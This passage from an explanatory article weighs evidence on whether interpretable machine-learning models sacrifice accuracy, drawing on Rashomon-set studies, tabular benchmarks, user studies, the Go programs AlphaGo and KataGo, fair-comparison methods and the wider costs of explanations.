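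Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that readable models aren't a random sample. They also prove a version of their result that doesn't need random sampling but assumes that every model in the Rashomon set has a close, readable neighbour. A large enough set must then contain several readable models. But the two sides mostly disagree about whether a good network has a readable neighbour, so the proof largely assumes the point in dispute.

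Their experiments used 38 datasets and five common learning methods, from simple weighted sums to large collections of decision trees. They estimated the size of each Rashomon set from weighted samples of 250,000 decision trees, with θ set to five percentage points. On the datasets with the largest sets, all five methods performed within about five points of one another, and the simpler methods also maintained their performance on new cases.

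Even on those datasets, only about one possible tree in 10³⁹ was good enough to be in the set. A random sample of any practical size would almost certainly contain none, so the argument works only if readable models are far better than random ones. That is plausible, because people choose readable forms that suit the problem. A tolerance of five points is also large for a bank or a hospital.

The practical advice still holds despite these objections. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several ordinary methods first, which takes little effort. If the methods all perform about equally well, a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

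### Comparisons on tables of data

In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An additive model computes a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, much as the loan model adds up points, so a person can plot each feature's effect.

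A larger study, described in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, covered nearly 100 datasets on subjects such as pricing, bankruptcy and medical diagnosis. On almost 70% of them, a more explainable model could replace a black box without losing accuracy. On the other 30% or so it couldn't, so a bank needs to know which group its own data fall into.

Interpretable neural networks for tabular data have also become competitive. *XNNTab* (2025) describes one that beat other interpretable models on nearly every dataset. It matched XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on another. It did worse than TabR, a strong recent neural network, on two datasets.

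Interpretable models can also take longer to train. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Methods that search for the smallest adequate model took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". For predicting quantities, the most accurate methods were usually additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. The ranking shows that interpretable methods differ widely in performance, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose against a black box.

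All these studies treat some types of model as readable by definition. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption on people. The researchers trained two interpretable and two black-box types of model on each of two public policy problems. One was finding Portuguese students at risk of failing. The other was estimating house prices in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors know which homes to inspect.

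Interpretable and black-box models performed similarly on general measures of accuracy, but the black boxes did better when Bell and colleagues counted only the top 25% of cases. That measure may matter more in practice, because a school that can tutor only a quarter of its students needs to identify the right quarter and gains nothing from ranking the rest more accurately.

Participants then tried to predict a model's output and to pick the feature that had mattered most. Each kind of model had 160 observations on each problem. Bell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes, and the highest scores on both tasks came from black boxes. When people saw a decision tree, they often chose the top feature as the most important, even when it wasn't. Extra information helped only if it didn't confuse them.

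This casts serious doubt on the assumption that a simple structure guarantees understanding. But it doesn't make the two kinds of model equivalent, because someone can learn to predict what a model will do without knowing how it does it.

### How far the results carry over to images and text

Columns in a table usually have a meaning of their own, such as age or blood pressure. Rudin and Carlson (2019) argue in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that most learning methods, if tuned properly, perform similarly on such data, but not on raw pixels or sound recordings. A weighted sum of pixels can recognise a handwritten zero in the middle of an image and fail when the zero moves slightly to one side. A convolutional network looks for the same pattern everywhere in the image, so it handles the shift much better.

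For images, a designer therefore has to restrict a neural network rather than replace it with a simpler model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that equally accurate models are common here too, because some networks that compare images with prototypes are as accurate as their unrestricted versions. ProtoPNet's successors support this, but they explain much less than an additive model does because they still use an ordinary network to find the matches.

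The evidence for text is even more limited and comes mostly from single systems such as Steerling-8B, which has no matching standard model to compare it with. We can infer little from the results on tables about how a large language model would perform under similar restrictions, and Semenova and colleagues warn that their method of measuring Rashomon sets may not suit images.

### Does hand-built knowledge lose in the end?

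If restrictions help mainly when data are scarce, they might become a handicap as data and computing grow. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that methods that make good use of more computing eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge, which he considered the main lesson of AI research.

The board game Go is a common example. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, first learned from human games and used hand-designed descriptions of the board. AlphaGo Zero used only the rules and the positions of the stones, and learned entirely by playing against itself. When the two programs played a match, Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11.

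The match doesn't show that the hand-designed inputs caused Master's loss, because other differences between the programs could explain part of the result. They shared a network design and a learning method, but Master also began by imitating people and judged positions partly by playing out quick simulated games, neither of which Zero did. The amount of training may have differed as well.

An ablation by David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, better isolates the effect of the inputs. KataGo also learns by playing against itself, but it receives some Go-specific facts, such as whether a group of stones can be captured in a forced sequence called a ladder. In shorter test runs without these inputs, it needed roughly one and a half times as much computation to reach the same strength. These runs can't show whether the inputs would still matter after unlimited training.

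The inputs did no obvious harm partly because KataGo still receives the whole board and can learn to ignore them. The tissue map is riskier because it replaces the scan. Expert knowledge is also likely to stay useful for longer in medicine than in Go, because a program can generate millions of new Go games with certain results, and medicine has no comparable way to generate new cases.

### What a fair comparison requires

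Most disagreements about how much performance interpretability sacrifices stem from what the interpretable model is compared with. Rudin questions whether it is fair to judge interpretable models by comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake by spending months on an interpretable design and then comparing it with an ordinary network on its default settings. Rudin and Carlson warn that differences in tuning can be larger than the differences between methods. *XNNTab* takes the results of some rival networks from other papers, which used different training procedures, so small gaps in that comparison mean little.

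Both models should also get the same amount of computing. If a readable model takes twice as long to train, the model it is compared with should get the extra time too, perhaps for a larger network or a search over more settings. Otherwise the comparison can hide the performance lost to interpretability or, as with Steerling-8B, whose rivals used more computing, exaggerate it.

Labelling is the expense that comparisons most often leave out. If a concept model trains on 10,000 images, each with one answer and ten concept labels, people have made 110,000 judgements. If images are plentiful and every judgement takes the same effort, the model should be compared with an ordinary network trained on answers for 110,000 images, not 10,000. Labels already made for other reasons, such as a radiologist's notes, add much less effort.

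Even a careful test on fixed data can miss a benefit of readable models. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different methods varied by at most 1% on the same data. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how people had collected it, and fixing these improved performance significantly. The most accurate models they found were small and readable. The corrected data might also have improved a black box, as better inputs improved the ordinary network in the loan example, but the readable model helped people find the corrections.

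Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Regulators could then see how much accuracy, if any, an interpretable model would lose, provided that someone also checked how hard the organisation had tried to make one accurate.

### Costs that accuracy tests don't measure

Beaudouin and colleagues list seven kinds of cost, and only one of them is a loss of accuracy:

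- **Design.** Each use may need its own form of explanation, and the legal requirements differ between countries.
- **Prediction accuracy.** A less accurate system can impose costs on society, for example by missing criminal transfers.
- **Decision logs.** Storing a record of every decision is expensive, and keeping personal data can conflict with privacy law.
- **Trade secrets.** Forced disclosure can reduce a company's ability to compete, and may hurt small firms more than large ones.
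- **Security and other policies.** Criminals who know how a fraud detector works can avoid it.
- **Future flexibility.** Giving a reason for one decision implies that the same reason will apply next time, even if the next case is different.
- **Innovation.** Requirements to explain a product can delay its release.

When there are no figures for a cost, they suggest rating it low, medium or high and comparing it with the matching benefit. A car that could kill someone justifies more spending on explanations than a system that recommends purchases.

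Post hoc explanations carry several of these burdens too, so they aren't arguments against interpretable design in particular. A bank that gives reasons for refusing a loan has to store records and be consistent with either approach. Design effort depends more on the method, and is lower for one like LIME that works on a finished network.

Rudin disputes the security argument. In her view, people can game a system mainly when it measures the wrong thing, and anyone who improves their credit score should become a better borrower. This standard is reasonable for credit scoring but works less well for detecting money laundering, where a criminal who learns which transfers look suspicious can change the pattern of payments and carry on.
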